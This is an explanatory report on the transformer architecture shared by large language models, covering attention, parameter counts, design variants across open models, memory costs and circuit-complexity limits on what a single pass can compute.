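# The transformer as the shared architecture of large language models, and what that implies for the systems built on it

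## The transformer, the base model and the product

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and computes how likely each possible next piece of text is. Chatbots, coding assistants and translation tools run on such models. Nearly all large language models with published designs use the same architecture, the transformer. Eight researchers working at Google proposed it for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017). They reported that their larger model, after three and a half days of training on eight graphics chips, beat every earlier system on a standard English-to-German test by more than two points of BLEU, the usual score for translations.

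"The model" can mean an architecture, a set of weights or a deployed system. The architecture is the plan of a network's computation, fixed before training. The weights are the numbers set by training, often billions of them, and they hold whatever the model has learned. A deployed system is a model together with the instructions, tools, filters and interface through which people use it. ChatGPT, released at the end of 2022, was a deployed system built on a version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5, whose architecture was a transformer.

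### One sentence through the network

*Transformer Explainer* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2024) presents a web page that runs GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, in the reader's browser. The example input is "Data visualization empowers", which the network has to continue.

A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Here the tokens are "Data", "visualization", "em" and "powers". Fragments are a compromise between single letters and whole words. *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (Phuong and Hutter, 2022) explains that single letters make the sequences very long, while whole words need a huge vocabulary and leave no way to handle a new word.

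Each token's number in the vocabulary picks out one vector, the token's embedding, from a large table. An embedding is a list of 512 numbers in the 2017 base model and 4,096 in Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model (anyone can download its weights) that Meta released in 2024. Attention by itself ignores the order of the tokens, so Vaswani and colleagues added to each embedding a second vector that depends only on the token's position.

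Then comes attention, the operation by which each position takes in a weighted mix of information from other positions. Three learned matrices turn each token's vector into three new ones: a query, a key and a value. To find how much the token at one position should draw on the token at another, the network takes the dot product of the first one's query with the second one's key (multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results). A large product means a good match. For all positions together, Vaswani and colleagues wrote the operation as

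Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, with one row per token, and d is the length of a key. QKᵀ is therefore a table with a score for every pair of tokens. The softmax function raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the total for its row, which gives positive weights that sum to 1 in each row. Multiplying these weights by V gives each token a weighted average of the values.

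Suppose the query of the third token, "em", scores 2 with the key of "Data", 1 with the key of "visualization" and 0 with its own key, after the division by √d. The exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the three values were the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), attention would output 0.67 of the first plus 0.24 of the second plus 0.09 of the third, or (0.76, 0.33). The arithmetic is the same in Llama 3 8B, where each value has 128 entries rather than two.

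Without the division by √d, softmax can put nearly all the weight on one key. If the entries of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d, so longer keys tend to produce larger scores. The keys in the 2017 model have 64 entries. Without the division, the scores in the example would have been 16, 8 and 0, and the weights 0.9997, 0.0003 and almost 0. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that when softmax produces weights this uneven, training gets almost no signal for correcting them.

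The fourth token, "powers", took no part in the example because a causal mask sets the score of every later token to minus infinity, which softmax turns into a weight of exactly zero. Each position therefore draws only on itself and the tokens before it. This lets the network train on every position in a text in a single pass, predicting the second token at "Data" and the third at "visualization" without access to the answers. The recurrent networks that dominated before 2017 had to process a text one token at a time, which wastes hardware built to do many multiplications in parallel. But the computation needed for full attention grows roughly with the square of the text's length, since four tokens make ten permitted pairs and a thousand make 500,500.

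A single set of attention weights per position would lose detail by averaging over many tokens. A transformer therefore runs several attention heads in parallel, each with its own query, key and value matrices, then joins their outputs and multiplies the result by another matrix. The 2017 model had 8 heads per layer, and Llama 3 8B has 32.

A feed-forward layer follows attention. It is a small network that processes each position separately, including the information attention has brought there from other positions. In the 2017 version, it expands each position's vector from 512 numbers to 2,048, sets the negative ones to zero, and compresses the result back to 512. Attention and the feed-forward layer each have a residual connection, which adds the layer's output to its input instead of replacing the input. This gives information a direct route through a deep stack of layers. Normalisation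 keeps the numbers in a steady range.

Each layer combines an attention step with a feed-forward step, and the network stacks many layers, each with its own weights. Llama 3 8B has 32. After the last layer, a matrix turns the final vector into one score per vocabulary entry, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities for the token after "powers". The software picks a token from that distribution, appends it to the text and runs the computation again. Because the pick usually involves chance, the same weights can produce different answers to the same question.

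Training uses the same next-token probabilities. If the network gives the true next token probability p, the loss at that position is −log p, which is about 0.69 when p is 1/2 and 4.6 when p is 1/100. An algorithm repeatedly adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, over trillions of tokens.

### Counting the weights of Llama 3 8B

The "8B" in the name stands for eight billion weights, or parameters, a figure anyone can check from the model's dimensions. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical report, lists 32 layers, vectors of 4,096 numbers, a feed-forward width of 14,336, and 32 attention heads that share 8 sets of keys and values. Each head uses 128 numbers, so the queries are 4,096 wide and the keys and values are 1,024 each. A copy of the configuration file on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, gives the exact vocabulary size,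 128,256 tokens, and shows that the input and output matrices are separate. The feed-forward layer is a SwiGLU, a type described in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020) that has three weight matrices instead of the original transformer's two.

| Part | Calculation | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Input embeddings | 128,256 × 4,096 | 525,336,576 |
| Attention | 32 × (2 × 4,096 × 4,096 + 2 × 4,096 × 1,024) | 1,342,177,280 |
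| Feed-forward layers | 32 × 3 × 4,096 × 14,336 | 5,637,144,576 |
| Normalisation | 65 × 4,096 | 266,240 |
| Output matrix | 128,256 × 4,096 | 525,336,576 |
| Total | | 8,030,261,248 |

Attention gave the 2017 paper its title, yet it accounts for only a sixth of the weights. The feed-forward layers hold 70 per cent.

Everything needed for this count fits on a page. The configuration file has two dozen entries, and Phuong and Hutter wrote out a complete GPT-style transformer, including its training and use, in under 50 lines of pseudocode. The eight billion weights, at two bytes each, fill about 16 gigabytes. The configuration and pseudocode don't determine the values of these weights. They start out random and training sets them, so two teams that use the same design but train on different texts end up with different models.

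According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Llama 3's architecture does not depart significantly from Llama 2's, and the improvement came mainly from better and more varied data and from greater scale. Llama 3 was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, compared with 1.8 trillion for Llama 2, and its largest model used almost 50 times as much training compute as Llama 2's largest. This is Meta's own attribution, but it is easy to believe because the architecture barely changed while data and compute grew so much.

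### Encoders, decoders and why the decoder won

The 2017 transformer had two halves, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder processed the sentence to be translated, and every position in it could draw on every other. The decoder wrote the translation one token at a time, using a causal mask, and also drew on the encoder's output. Researchers soon tried using each half on its own.

In *BERT* (2018), Devlin, Chang and colleagues kept only the encoder and trained it to fill in hidden words from the context on both sides. With one output layer added for each task, it set records on eleven language tests. It was good for classifying text or finding an answer in a passage, but not for writing. Google's T5, introduced in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), kept both the encoder and the decoder. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain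 Verticals* (2026) recounts that T5 treated every task as text in and text out, with a label such as "translate English to German:" in front of the input, and came in sizes from 60 million to 11 billion parameters. OpenAI's GPT series kept only the decoder, the form used in the example above. According to Phuong and Hutter, the main architectural difference between BERT and GPT is the mask.

Decoder-only models were less popular at first. *Network Edge Inference for Large Language Models* (2026) dates their rise to OpenAI's release of GPT-3 in 2020. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) attributes it to the models' general abilities and the simplicity of typing a prompt and getting a response. They can take on any task phrased as text to continue, with no added output layer and no division into input and target.

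Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Encoder-Decoder or Decoder-Only?*, doubt that the field moved to decoder-only models because they were better, and attribute the shift mostly to the success of the GPT models. At Google DeepMind they trained both forms on the same public corpus, at sizes from about 150 million to 8 billion parameters. Straight after pretraining, the decoder-only models made better predictions for the same compute, except at the smallest amounts, and did far better on tasks given with few or no examples. After further training on instructions, the encoder-decoder models caught up, and they ran faster. Architecture wasn't the only difference, since the encoder-decoder models had to predict only the second half of each text and so learned from half as many target tokens. But *What Language Model Architecture and Pretraining Objective Work Best for Zero-Shot Generalization?*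 (2022) had already found the same pattern. The decoder's advantage is real when people use a model with little further training, but it shrinks or vanishes with more, so some of its dominance is probably due to history.

Decoder-only models still dominate. Of the models that *An Empirical Study of Recent Large Language Models* (2026) compares, only T5 and a recent successor, *T5Gemma 2* (2025), are known to have an encoder. The other open models are decoder-only, and OpenAI has not disclosed the architecture of GPT-5. Even T5Gemma 2 was built from an existing decoder-only model, whose weights its developers used to initialize both the encoder and the decoder before training further.

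### From pretraining to product

Pretraining produces a base model by setting the weights through next-token prediction on a broad body of text. Post-training continues training from those weights to turn the base model into an assistant or a specialised model, using examples of instructions and good answers, and people's judgements of which answers are better. A developer then adds instructions, tools, filters and an interface to make a deployed system.

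A base model is odd to use directly because it continues whatever text it is given. Hugging Face's *Meta Llama 3 8B*, the download page for the base version, gives "Once upon a time," as a sample prompt for the model to continue as a story. Given a question, the model may well produce more questions, since lists of questions are common on the web. Meta's report says that the pretrained model does not yet follow instructions or behave like an assistant. Meta therefore released each size as both a base model and an "Instruct" model. Microsoft's *Meta Llama 3 8B*, a catalogue entry for cloud customers, recommends using the instruction-tuned models for chat and adapting the pretrained ones for other uses.

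The second recommendation, fine-tuning, is how one base model becomes many. It means training an existing model further on a narrower set of examples. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that pretraining a large commercial model may take months, while a small dataset is enough to adapt it to a new task. Meta used up to 16,000 top-end chips to train its largest Llama 3 model, while Hugging Face's *Welcome Llama 3*, an announcement for developers, includes an example of fine-tuning the 8B model on a single chip. The two models differ fiftyfold in size, which exaggerates the contrast, but the gap is still large enough to explain why most organisations adapt a base model rather than make their own.

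### Four things two systems may share

People often say that AI products are "all the same underneath," which can be true or false depending on what they mean.

Someone who switches from Meta's Llama 3 to Alibaba's Qwen 3 gets a different developer and different weights but still uses a transformer. The two models also share smaller parts of their design. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists both, along with DeepSeek-V2 and Kimi K2, as using the SwiGLU feed-forward layer. A shared design does not imply that any weight in one model equals the corresponding weight in another.

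Two language models may share training data. Chatbots from rival companies can repeat the same mistake about a small town because both companies trained on the same web page about it. Models that share data can still differ in design. In the DeepMind experiment, encoder-decoder and decoder-only models both trained on RedPajama, an open reproduction of the corpus Meta assembled for the first Llama. A team that trains on RedPajama therefore shares much of Meta's data without using Meta's weights.

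Two systems may share weights, either because they run the same model or because their models were developed from the same base model. For example, a shop might run its chatbot on Llama 3 8B Instruct and screen the conversations with Llama Guard 2, a safety filter that Meta released alongside it. Meta made both by further training the same base model. If that base model has a blind spot, the chatbot and the filter meant to catch its errors could both have inherited it.

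Two products may also share a running service. A bank's help desk and a homework app may both send their users' questions to one hosted model. If the service goes down, both stop working. If its operator replaces the model, both change on the same day, perhaps without any action by the bank or the app's maker. Shared weights alone don't have this effect. When Llama 3 was released, developers could run it through Hugging Face, Google Cloud or Amazon's SageMaker, and a failure at one would have left the same weights working at the other two.

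Products on the same service normally share weights. Models that share weights also share the data those weights were trained on and, usually, a design (T5Gemma 2, an encoder-decoder model built from a decoder-only model, is an exception). Systems can share a design without sharing any of the rest. The rest of this report is about what a shared design implies when data, weights and service all differ, and what changes as systems share more than the design.

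## Published designs: how alike current models are

Running an open-weight model requires its configuration as well as its weights, so developers publish both, and outsiders can compare the designs. Sebastian Raschka's *Attention Mechanism Distribution* compares 138 models. Raschka writes about language-model design and keeps an online gallery with a diagram and the main dimensions of each model. The table shows his count of models by attention mechanism as of 2 December 2026. Models that combine several mechanisms appear in more than one row.

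| Mechanism | Models | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Grouped-query attention | 96 | 70% |
| Sliding-window patterns | 46 | 33% |
| Multi-head latent attention | 36 | 26% |
| Delta or other linear-attention layers | 23 | 17% |
| DeepSeek Sparse Attention | 14 | 10% |
| Mamba-type or mLSTM layers | 9 | 7% |
| Original multi-head attention | 4 | 3% |
| No self-attention | 1 | 1% |

Self-attention is attention among the positions of a single text, as in the "Data visualization empowers" example. Of the 138 models, 132 use grouped-query or latent attention, which are versions of self-attention that need less memory. Only four keep the 2017 form, in which every head has its own keys and values.

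Raschka adds a card when he works through a model's report, as he explains in *Inside the LLM Architecture Gallery*, so these shares don't represent the market or the field. For models that also handle images, he covers only the language part. Thirteen of the cards are Alibaba's Qwen models, and DeepSeek V3 and DeepSeek R1 have a card each, although R1 is V3 with further training. Recent releases also weigh heavily, since the *LLM Architecture Gallery* held only 102 models on 5 September. The count is good evidence that grouped-query attention is the usual choice and that nearly all models keep some attention, but it can't support a finer ranking.

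### From GPT-2 XL to Kimi K3

Four models show how the parts have changed. GPT-2 XL is the largest version of OpenAI's 2019 model. Llama 3 8B came out in April 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek V3 that December. Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, released the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026. It was by far the biggest open-weight model at that point, according to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*. Its dimensions here come from Moonshot's model card, published under the company's brand name, Kimi.

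| | GPT-2 XL | Llama 3 8B | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 1.5 billion | 8 billion | 671 billion | 2.8 trillion |
| Weights used per token | all | all | 37 billion | 104 billion |
| Layers | 48 | 32 | 61 | 93 |
| Attention | multi-head | grouped-query | latent | 69 linear, 24 latent |
| Position signal | learned vectors | rotary | rotary | none |
| Normalisation | LayerNorm | RMSNorm | RMSNorm | RMSNorm |
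| Feed-forward function | GELU | SwiGLU | SwiGLU | SiTU-GLU |
| Experts per layer | – | – | 256 + 1 shared | 896 + 2 shared |
| Longest text (tokens) | 1,024 | 8,192 | about 128,000 | 1,048,576 |

The smallest change is in normalisation. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of a vector's entries from each entry and divides by their standard deviation, then applies a learned scale and adds a learned bias. RMSNorm drops the subtraction and the bias, and divides by the root mean square of the entries instead. Before any learned scaling, LayerNorm turns the vector (3, 1, −1) into (1.22, 0, −1.22), and RMSNorm turns it into (1.57, 0.52, −0.52). The two give the same result for a vector whose mean is zero.

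In real networks, the mean that LayerNorm subtracts is usually close to zero. Yang, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge-Preserving LLM Architecture Standardization*, measured it in Orion-14B, a model that uses LayerNorm. At a typical normalisation step, 99 per cent of the vectors had a mean no larger than a hundredth of their standard deviation. They then replaced LayerNorm with RMSNorm and copied all the other weights. One version's average score on six standard tests fell from about 61 to 31, mostly because the learned biases were gone. Four days of training on one chip to imitate the original model brought the score back to within a point. So two parts can be nearly equivalent without being interchangeable in a network already trained with one of them.

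Developers also disagree about where to put normalisation. The 2017 transformer normalised after each attention and feed-forward layer, while GPT-2 and most later models normalise before each one. In *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, Raschka notes that OLMo 2, from the Allen Institute for AI, went back to normalising afterwards, and that Google's Gemma 3 does both.

The way models encode position has changed more. GPT-2 learned one vector for each of its 1,024 positions and added it to the token's embedding. Rotary position embedding, or RoPE, instead takes the entries of each query and key in pairs, treats each pair as a point on a plane, and rotates that point by an angle proportional to the token's position. Suppose the angle is 30 degrees per position and a query and a key both start as (1, 0). At positions 5 and 3, they end up 60 degrees apart, so their dot product is 0.5. At positions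 105 and 103, it is also 0.5. Position therefore affects the score only through the distance between the two tokens.

Kimi K3 has no position signal in any layer. Token order still affects its output, because the causal mask lets each token draw only on itself and earlier tokens, and because K3's linear-attention layers process tokens in sequence. Raschka thinks K3 is the first frontier-level model designed this way. SmolLM3, a small model from Hugging Face, leaves out position signals only in every fourth layer.

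In the feed-forward layer, GPT-2 used GELU, a smoothed version of the 2017 rule that sets negative numbers to zero. SwiGLU uses its third matrix as a gate:

SwiGLU(x) = W₂(swish(W₁x) ⊙ W₃x), where swish(z) = z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The sign ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry, so one expanded copy of the vector controls how much of the other gets through. W₂ then compresses the result to the original width. Kimi K3 keeps the gate but replaces swish with a function that Moonshot calls the Sigmoid Tanh Unit. According to the K3 launch post (Kimi, 2026), this is meant to give better control of the activations, the numbers that pass between layers.

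A mixture of experts is a bigger departure. Each layer has many feed-forward blocks, called experts, instead of one, and a small network called a router picks a few of them for each token. In DeepSeek V3, the router picks eight of 256 experts in a layer, and an additional shared expert processes every token. The model uses 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for each token, or 5.5 per cent. Kimi K3 uses 3.7 per cent. It also halves the width of each vector, from 7,168 numbers to 3,584, before the experts process it, which reduces the computation each expert does. The first three layers of DeepSeek V3 and the first layer of K3 have an ordinary feed-forward block. According to Raschka, this is because early routing is unstable and can disrupt the processing of basic features of the text.

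Kimi K3 changes the residual connection, which had stayed the same since 2017. It replaces the plain sum with "attention residuals", in which a layer uses learned weights to combine the outputs of earlier parts of the network. SGLang's *Kimi K3*, a guide from the developers of a program for running models, describes how the 93 layers are grouped into eight blocks for this purpose. According to Raschka, the change adds about 4 per cent to the cost of training and 2 per cent to the cost of running the model.

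Hardly any component of GPT-2 XL appears in Kimi K3 in its original form, but the two models have the same arrangement. Both use a step that moves information between positions, then a step that processes each position separately, with residual connections around both steps and a next-token prediction at the end.

### The memory each token takes up

Most of the changes to attention since GPT-2 save memory. To write the next token, a model needs the keys and values of all the earlier ones. Computing them afresh each time would be wasteful, so the software stores them in a KV cache, which grows with every token. With ordinary or grouped-query attention, the number of bytes one token adds is

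2 × layers × key-value heads × entries per head × 2

For each token, the cache holds a key and a value for every key-value head in every layer, and each entry is a 16-bit number that takes 2 bytes. GPT-2 XL has 48 layers and 25 heads of 64 entries, so it needs 307,200 bytes per token, or 300 KiB (a KiB is 1,024 bytes). Llama 3 8B has 32 layers and 8 key-value heads of 128 entries, so it needs 131,072 bytes, or 128 KiB. That is less than half the cache per token of GPT-2 XL, although Llama 3 8B has more than five times as many weights.

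Grouped-query attention accounts for the saving. Llama 3 8B has 32 query heads, and each group of four shares one set of keys and values. If every head had its own set, as in GPT-2, each token would add 512 KiB to the cache. The difference matters most for long texts. GPT-2 XL's cache never exceeds 300 MiB, because the model accepts only 1,024 tokens. At the same rate per token, the longest text Kimi K3 accepts would need 300 GiB, about a hundred times the size of GPT-2 XL's weights at 16 bits.

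Multi-head latent attention compresses the keys and values instead of sharing them. For each token, a layer stores one short vector, the latent, and reconstructs the keys and values from it when needed. In DeepSeek V3, the latent has 512 entries, and the rotary signal adds another 64. Raschka calculates that the model therefore stores 68.6 KiB per token (61 layers × 576 entries × 2 bytes). Ordinary multi-head attention with DeepSeek V3's 128 heads of 128 entries would need about 3.8 MiB per token, 57 times as much.

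A sliding window limits how far back a layer can reach. In Gemma 3, five layers out of six cover only the latest 1,024 tokens, and the sixth covers the whole text, so information from further back can still arrive through it. Per-token memory figures are misleading for such models. Raschka puts Google's Gemma 4 31B at 850 KiB per token, but 800 KiB of that belongs to sliding-window layers, which can discard a token once it has left the window.

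DeepSeek Sparse Attention also restricts each token to part of the earlier text, but training determines which part. A small extra component, the indexer, scores all the earlier tokens against the current one, and the attention layer uses only the best matches. In *A Visual Guide to Attention Variants in Modern LLMs*, Raschka contrasts this with the sliding window, whose designers fix the choice in advance. In November 2026 Moonshot put sparse attention into 24 layers of an updated model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. Those layers use at most 2,048 earlier tokens, or one in 512 at the maximum text length. This reduces computation, but all the earlier tokens must stay in memory because a later token may need them, and the indexer stores keys of its own. DeepSeek V3.2, which added the mechanism to V3's design, uses 83.9 KiB of memory per token, compared with V3's 68.6 KiB.

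Linear-attention layers avoid the growing cache altogether. They replace the look back over the text with a running summary of fixed size, a matrix S. In Gated DeltaNet, the type in several Qwen models, each token with key k and value v updates the matrix as follows:

S_new = αS(I − βkkᵀ) + βvkᵀ

I is the identity matrix, and k has length 1. Multiplying S by a key retrieves the value stored under it. The update removes a fraction β of the value S held under k and adds the same fraction of v. α, a number between 0 and 1, makes older contents fade. If β and α are both 1, the new value replaces the old one completely. The layer's output is S multiplied by the token's query. Kimi Delta Attention, the version in K3, has a separate α for each feature, so some contents can fade faster than others.

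The summary can hold only a limited amount, and retrieving from it is less exact than looking back at every token, so these models keep some full-attention layers, typically one in four. Training experiments are needed to show whether this mixture reduces quality, but its effect on memory can be calculated. According to codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, each head in a Kimi Delta Attention layer keeps one matrix of 128 × 128 numbers. With 96 heads in each of 69 layers, that makes about 109 million numbers, or some 207 MiB at 16 bits, however long the context is. Only the 24 latent-attention layers add to the cache as the context grows. If their latents are as wide as DeepSeek V3's, each token adds 27 KiB, less than a tenth of the figure for GPT-2 XL, even though Kimi K3 has nearly 2,000 times as many weights.

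### Designs that other developers took over

Other developers can also reuse a published configuration. Moonshot's Kimi K2, released in 2025, uses DeepSeek V3's architecture with more experts and fewer attention heads, and has a trillion weights instead of 671 billion. The French company Mistral changed even less in its Mistral Large 3, which has half as many experts as DeepSeek V3, each twice as large, and an added component for images. Raschka found the two architectures otherwise identical.

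He argues that Mistral probably trained the model from scratch, since it uses Mistral's own tokenizer. A different tokenizer cuts text into different tokens, so DeepSeek's embedding table would be of little use. If he is right, DeepSeek V3 and Mistral Large 3 have nearly the same design but share no trained weights. Reusing weights is a separate practice and is documented separately.

More often, developers copy single parts. DeepSeek introduced latent attention in 2024. Raschka's table lists 36 models that use it, and 30 of them come from other developers, including Tencent, Baidu and the Indian company Sarvam. Sarvam used it only in its 105-billion-weight model and kept grouped-query attention in its 30-billion-weight one. This fits what colleagues told Raschka, that latent attention is harder to get right below about 100 billion weights. GLM-4.5, from the Chinese company Z.ai, copied the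 three ordinary layers at the start of DeepSeek V3. The narrowed experts in Kimi K3 had already appeared in Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. The American company Fireworks built Ember-1 on K3's architecture within two months of K3's release (Raschka, 2026, *LLM Architecture Gallery Changelog*).

One reason to copy a design is that it may matter less than how the model is trained and run. Raschka suspects that much of the advantage now comes from training methods and how developers run the models. Another reason is that some leaderboards and production systems do not accept models that need custom code. Yang and colleagues converted Orion-14B partly to avoid this restriction. They describe a common template for open models, a decoder-only stack with rotary positions, RMSNorm and SwiGLU. Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 all follow it.

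### Recurrence, loops and diffusion

xLSTM 7B is the only model in the table without self-attention. It is a recurrent network, descended from the kind that transformers displaced. Each of its layers keeps a matrix of fixed size, so its cache does not grow as it processes more tokens. It is also small by current standards, with seven billion weights.

Looped transformers keep attention but run the same layers more than once. ByteDance's Ouro-Thinking 2.6B sends each token through its 48 layers four times, which gives it the computation of a network four times as deep without storing more weights. Its cache is as large as that deeper network's, because every pass produces its own keys and values. Raschka calculates that each token adds 1.5 MiB to the cache, twelve times as much as in Llama 3 8B, which has three times as many weights. Keeping the keys and values from only one pass would reduce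 that to 384 KiB. Dory1.0 4B repeats only its middle 20 layers, once.

Text-diffusion models seem to depart most from the shared design, because they don't write from left to right. Google's DiffusionGemma starts with a block of 256 random tokens and revises them all together until they form a text. Its training keeps each token of a clean passage with probability κ and otherwise replaces it with a random token from the vocabulary, so at κ = 0.5 about half the passage is noise. The network learns to predict the original tokens at every level of corruption, from light to total.

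The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) states that DiffusionGemma needs 12 passes on average to produce a block, or around 20 tokens per pass. An ordinary model produces one token per pass, or three to six with the best methods for drafting ahead. DiffusionGemma therefore generates roughly 1,500 tokens a second on a single top-end chip. Within a pass, the model fills each position without access to what it is choosing for the others, so neighbouring words can clash until a later pass repairs them. In Google's announcement, *DiffusionGemma*, O'Donoghue and Flennerhag (2026) state that its output is worse than that of the standard Gemma 4, which they recommend where quality matters most. They add that the speed advantage shrinks in busy data centres, where an ordinary model can keep a chip fully occupied by serving many users together.

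DiffusionGemma is still a transformer. Google made it by further training Gemma 4 26B A4B, a mixture-of-experts model, on less than a tenth as many tokens as the original training used. The main change to attention is in the mask, which lets all 256 positions in a block attend to one another but stays causal for the text before the block. The finished model can also write one token at a time, with only slightly worse results. Diffusion changes how the network is trained and used but doesn't require a different architecture, so it is inaccurate to call diffusion language models an alternative to the transformer.

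### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google disclose

The count covers models whose configurations anyone can inspect. The leading closed models are missing from it, and their developers publish far less.

In 2023 OpenAI described GPT-4 as a Transformer-style model but withheld its size and all other architectural details. Anthropic wrote that year that its Claude models used a transformer architecture. Neither company publishes configurations for the closed models it sells now. Google has been a little more open, describing its Gemini 2.5 models as sparse mixtures of experts. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, an index of short overviews, has an entry for each main Gemini release up to Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026, but these cards cannot replace a configuration file. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card*, for instance, names the type of chip used in training, which reveals little about the network.

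The rest is inference of uneven quality. In 2025, OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. Both are mixtures of experts with grouped-query attention and a sliding window in every second layer. They show which parts OpenAI's engineers consider sound, but Raschka thinks OpenAI designed them for release and that they are probably not copies of GPT-4. xAI provided better evidence when it released the weights of Grok 2.5, previously its main commercial model. Its architecture is fairly standard, with eight large experts per layer, but this is evidence about only one formerly closed model, from 2024.

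Figures also circulate for models whose designs have not been published. Digital Applied (2026), a marketing firm's blog, says GPT-5.5 has about 1.8 trillion weights and uses 110 billion of them per token, but labels these figures "rumored". The same post says, also on the basis of rumour, that the Claude models have not followed the general move to mixtures of experts.

All the leading closed models very probably have attention layers. Three companies once confirmed using a transformer, or a design built on one, and would need a strong reason to abandon it. The open models closest to theirs in ability all have attention. Nobody outside the companies can tell how many layers use full attention and how many use a sparse or linear substitute.

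### "They are all transformers"

Whether large language models are all transformers, as is often claimed, depends on how much of the 2017 design a model must keep to count as one. If any network with self-attention counts, all of Raschka's 138 models except xLSTM 7B qualify.

A stricter definition demands attention in every layer. That rules out the 23 models with linear-attention layers and the nine with Mamba-type or mLSTM layers, which also keep a running state of fixed size. No model is in both groups, so at most 106 remain. (The figure is an upper limit because some models mix in short convolutions, for which the table has no row.)

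A still stricter test is whether a model uses full attention in every layer, so that each position can draw on every earlier one. This excludes the 46 models with sliding-window patterns and another 12 that use sparse or compressed attention. At most 48 models pass, about a third, including Llama 3 8B, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 but not Kimi K3. No model in the table, not even GPT-2 XL, matches the exact 2017 network, with its encoder, fixed position vectors and original normalisation.

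The boundary between transformers and recurrent models is partly a matter of taste. Raschka considers Kimi Linear, the smaller forerunner of K3, a transformer with recurrent components. He considers Nvidia's Nemotron models, which use attention in only a few layers, recurrent models with transformer components, but admits that they could all be put in the same category.

The loose definition is good enough for everyday purposes, and by that definition nearly all open models are transformers. Relying on it becomes risky when an argument depends on a particular property. For example, the computation required for attention grows with the square of the text's length in every layer of Llama 3 8B but in only 24 of the 93 layers in Kimi K3, so this growth can't be inferred just from a model being a transformer. A theorem about networks with full attention in every layer applies directly to at most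 48 of these 138 models, and for the others someone has to check whether the proof still works.

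## Mathematical results: limits that models of this design share

Some limits follow from a model's configuration alone. A proof of such a limit shows that no setting of the weights would let the model perform a given task. It therefore applies equally to Meta's model and to a rival's with the same configuration, even if the two companies trained on entirely different texts.

### What fits into one pass

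Merrill and Sabharwal proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) that any problem a transformer can solve in one pass lies in the class TC⁰, provided that its numbers have on the order of log n bits when the input has n tokens. TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of threshold gates can solve with a depth that stays constant as the input grows and a number of gates that grows at most polynomially. A threshold gate takes any number of bits and outputs 1 if at least (or at most) k of them are 1. A circuit's depth is the length of its longest chain of gates from input to output.

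This limit arises because the number of layers is fixed. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers whether the text has ten tokens or eight thousand. Each layer multiplies, compares and adds numbers, and threshold gates can add even a very long list in a constant number of steps. A longer text therefore makes the equivalent circuit wider but no deeper. Merrill and Sabharwal trace the limit to the parallelism that makes transformers quick to train, and they suspect that any equally parallel architecture has similar limits.

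More precise arithmetic doesn't lift the bound. Real models use a fixed precision, typically 16 bits, which is more restrictive than the theorem requires. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the bound to precision far beyond anything practical.

Merrill and Sabharwal analysed full attention, but their argument still holds for most of the changes developers have made since. Grouped-query and latent attention change only how a layer produces its keys and values, and a sliding window masks more of the scores. Choosing the 2,048 best-matching tokens, or the eight best experts, takes only comparing and counting, which threshold gates can do in constant depth. Linear-attention layers need separate treatment because the limit does not apply to some kinds.

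### Five cups

Suppose five cups stand in a row, marked A to E, and someone swaps them two at a time. Swapping the first and third cups and then the third and fifth gives the order CBEDA. The same two swaps in the opposite order give EBADC. Where each cup ends up therefore depends on the sequence of swaps, not just on how often each one occurred.

Following the swaps one at a time takes as many steps as there are swaps. Combining neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combining the resulting rearrangements in pairs, and so on, takes only ten rounds for 1,024 swaps. NC¹ is the class of problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve with a depth proportional to log n, and the five-cup problem is among the hardest in it. If constant-depth threshold circuits could solve this problem, they could solve everything in NC¹. So, assuming that TC⁰ and NC¹ are different classes, no transformer can track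 five cups through arbitrarily many swaps in one pass. The four-cup version is easier and lies in TC⁰.

Nobody has proved that TC⁰ and NC¹ are different. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues) lists TC⁰ ≠ NC¹ as a conjecture, and the many breakthroughs in complexity theory in the autumn of 2026 don't seem to have brought a proof nearer. On 24 November Anthropic published a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, that the proof supplies no technique for separating the traditional classes. For circuits in general, nobody can yet show that any problem in NP needs more than a linear number of gates, according to *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (Chukhin, 2026). The conjecture that TC⁰ ≠ NC¹ is still reasonable, but similar conjectures in other areas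 have recently turned out to be false. Refuting it would require a shallow method for a problem that seems to need depth.

Even if the conjecture is true, the limit applies only to sufficiently long inputs. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers. If each layer performs one round of pairing, 13 layers are enough for 8,192 swaps, more than the model can fit in its context. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a setting of the weights that lets the model track the cups through any text it accepts.

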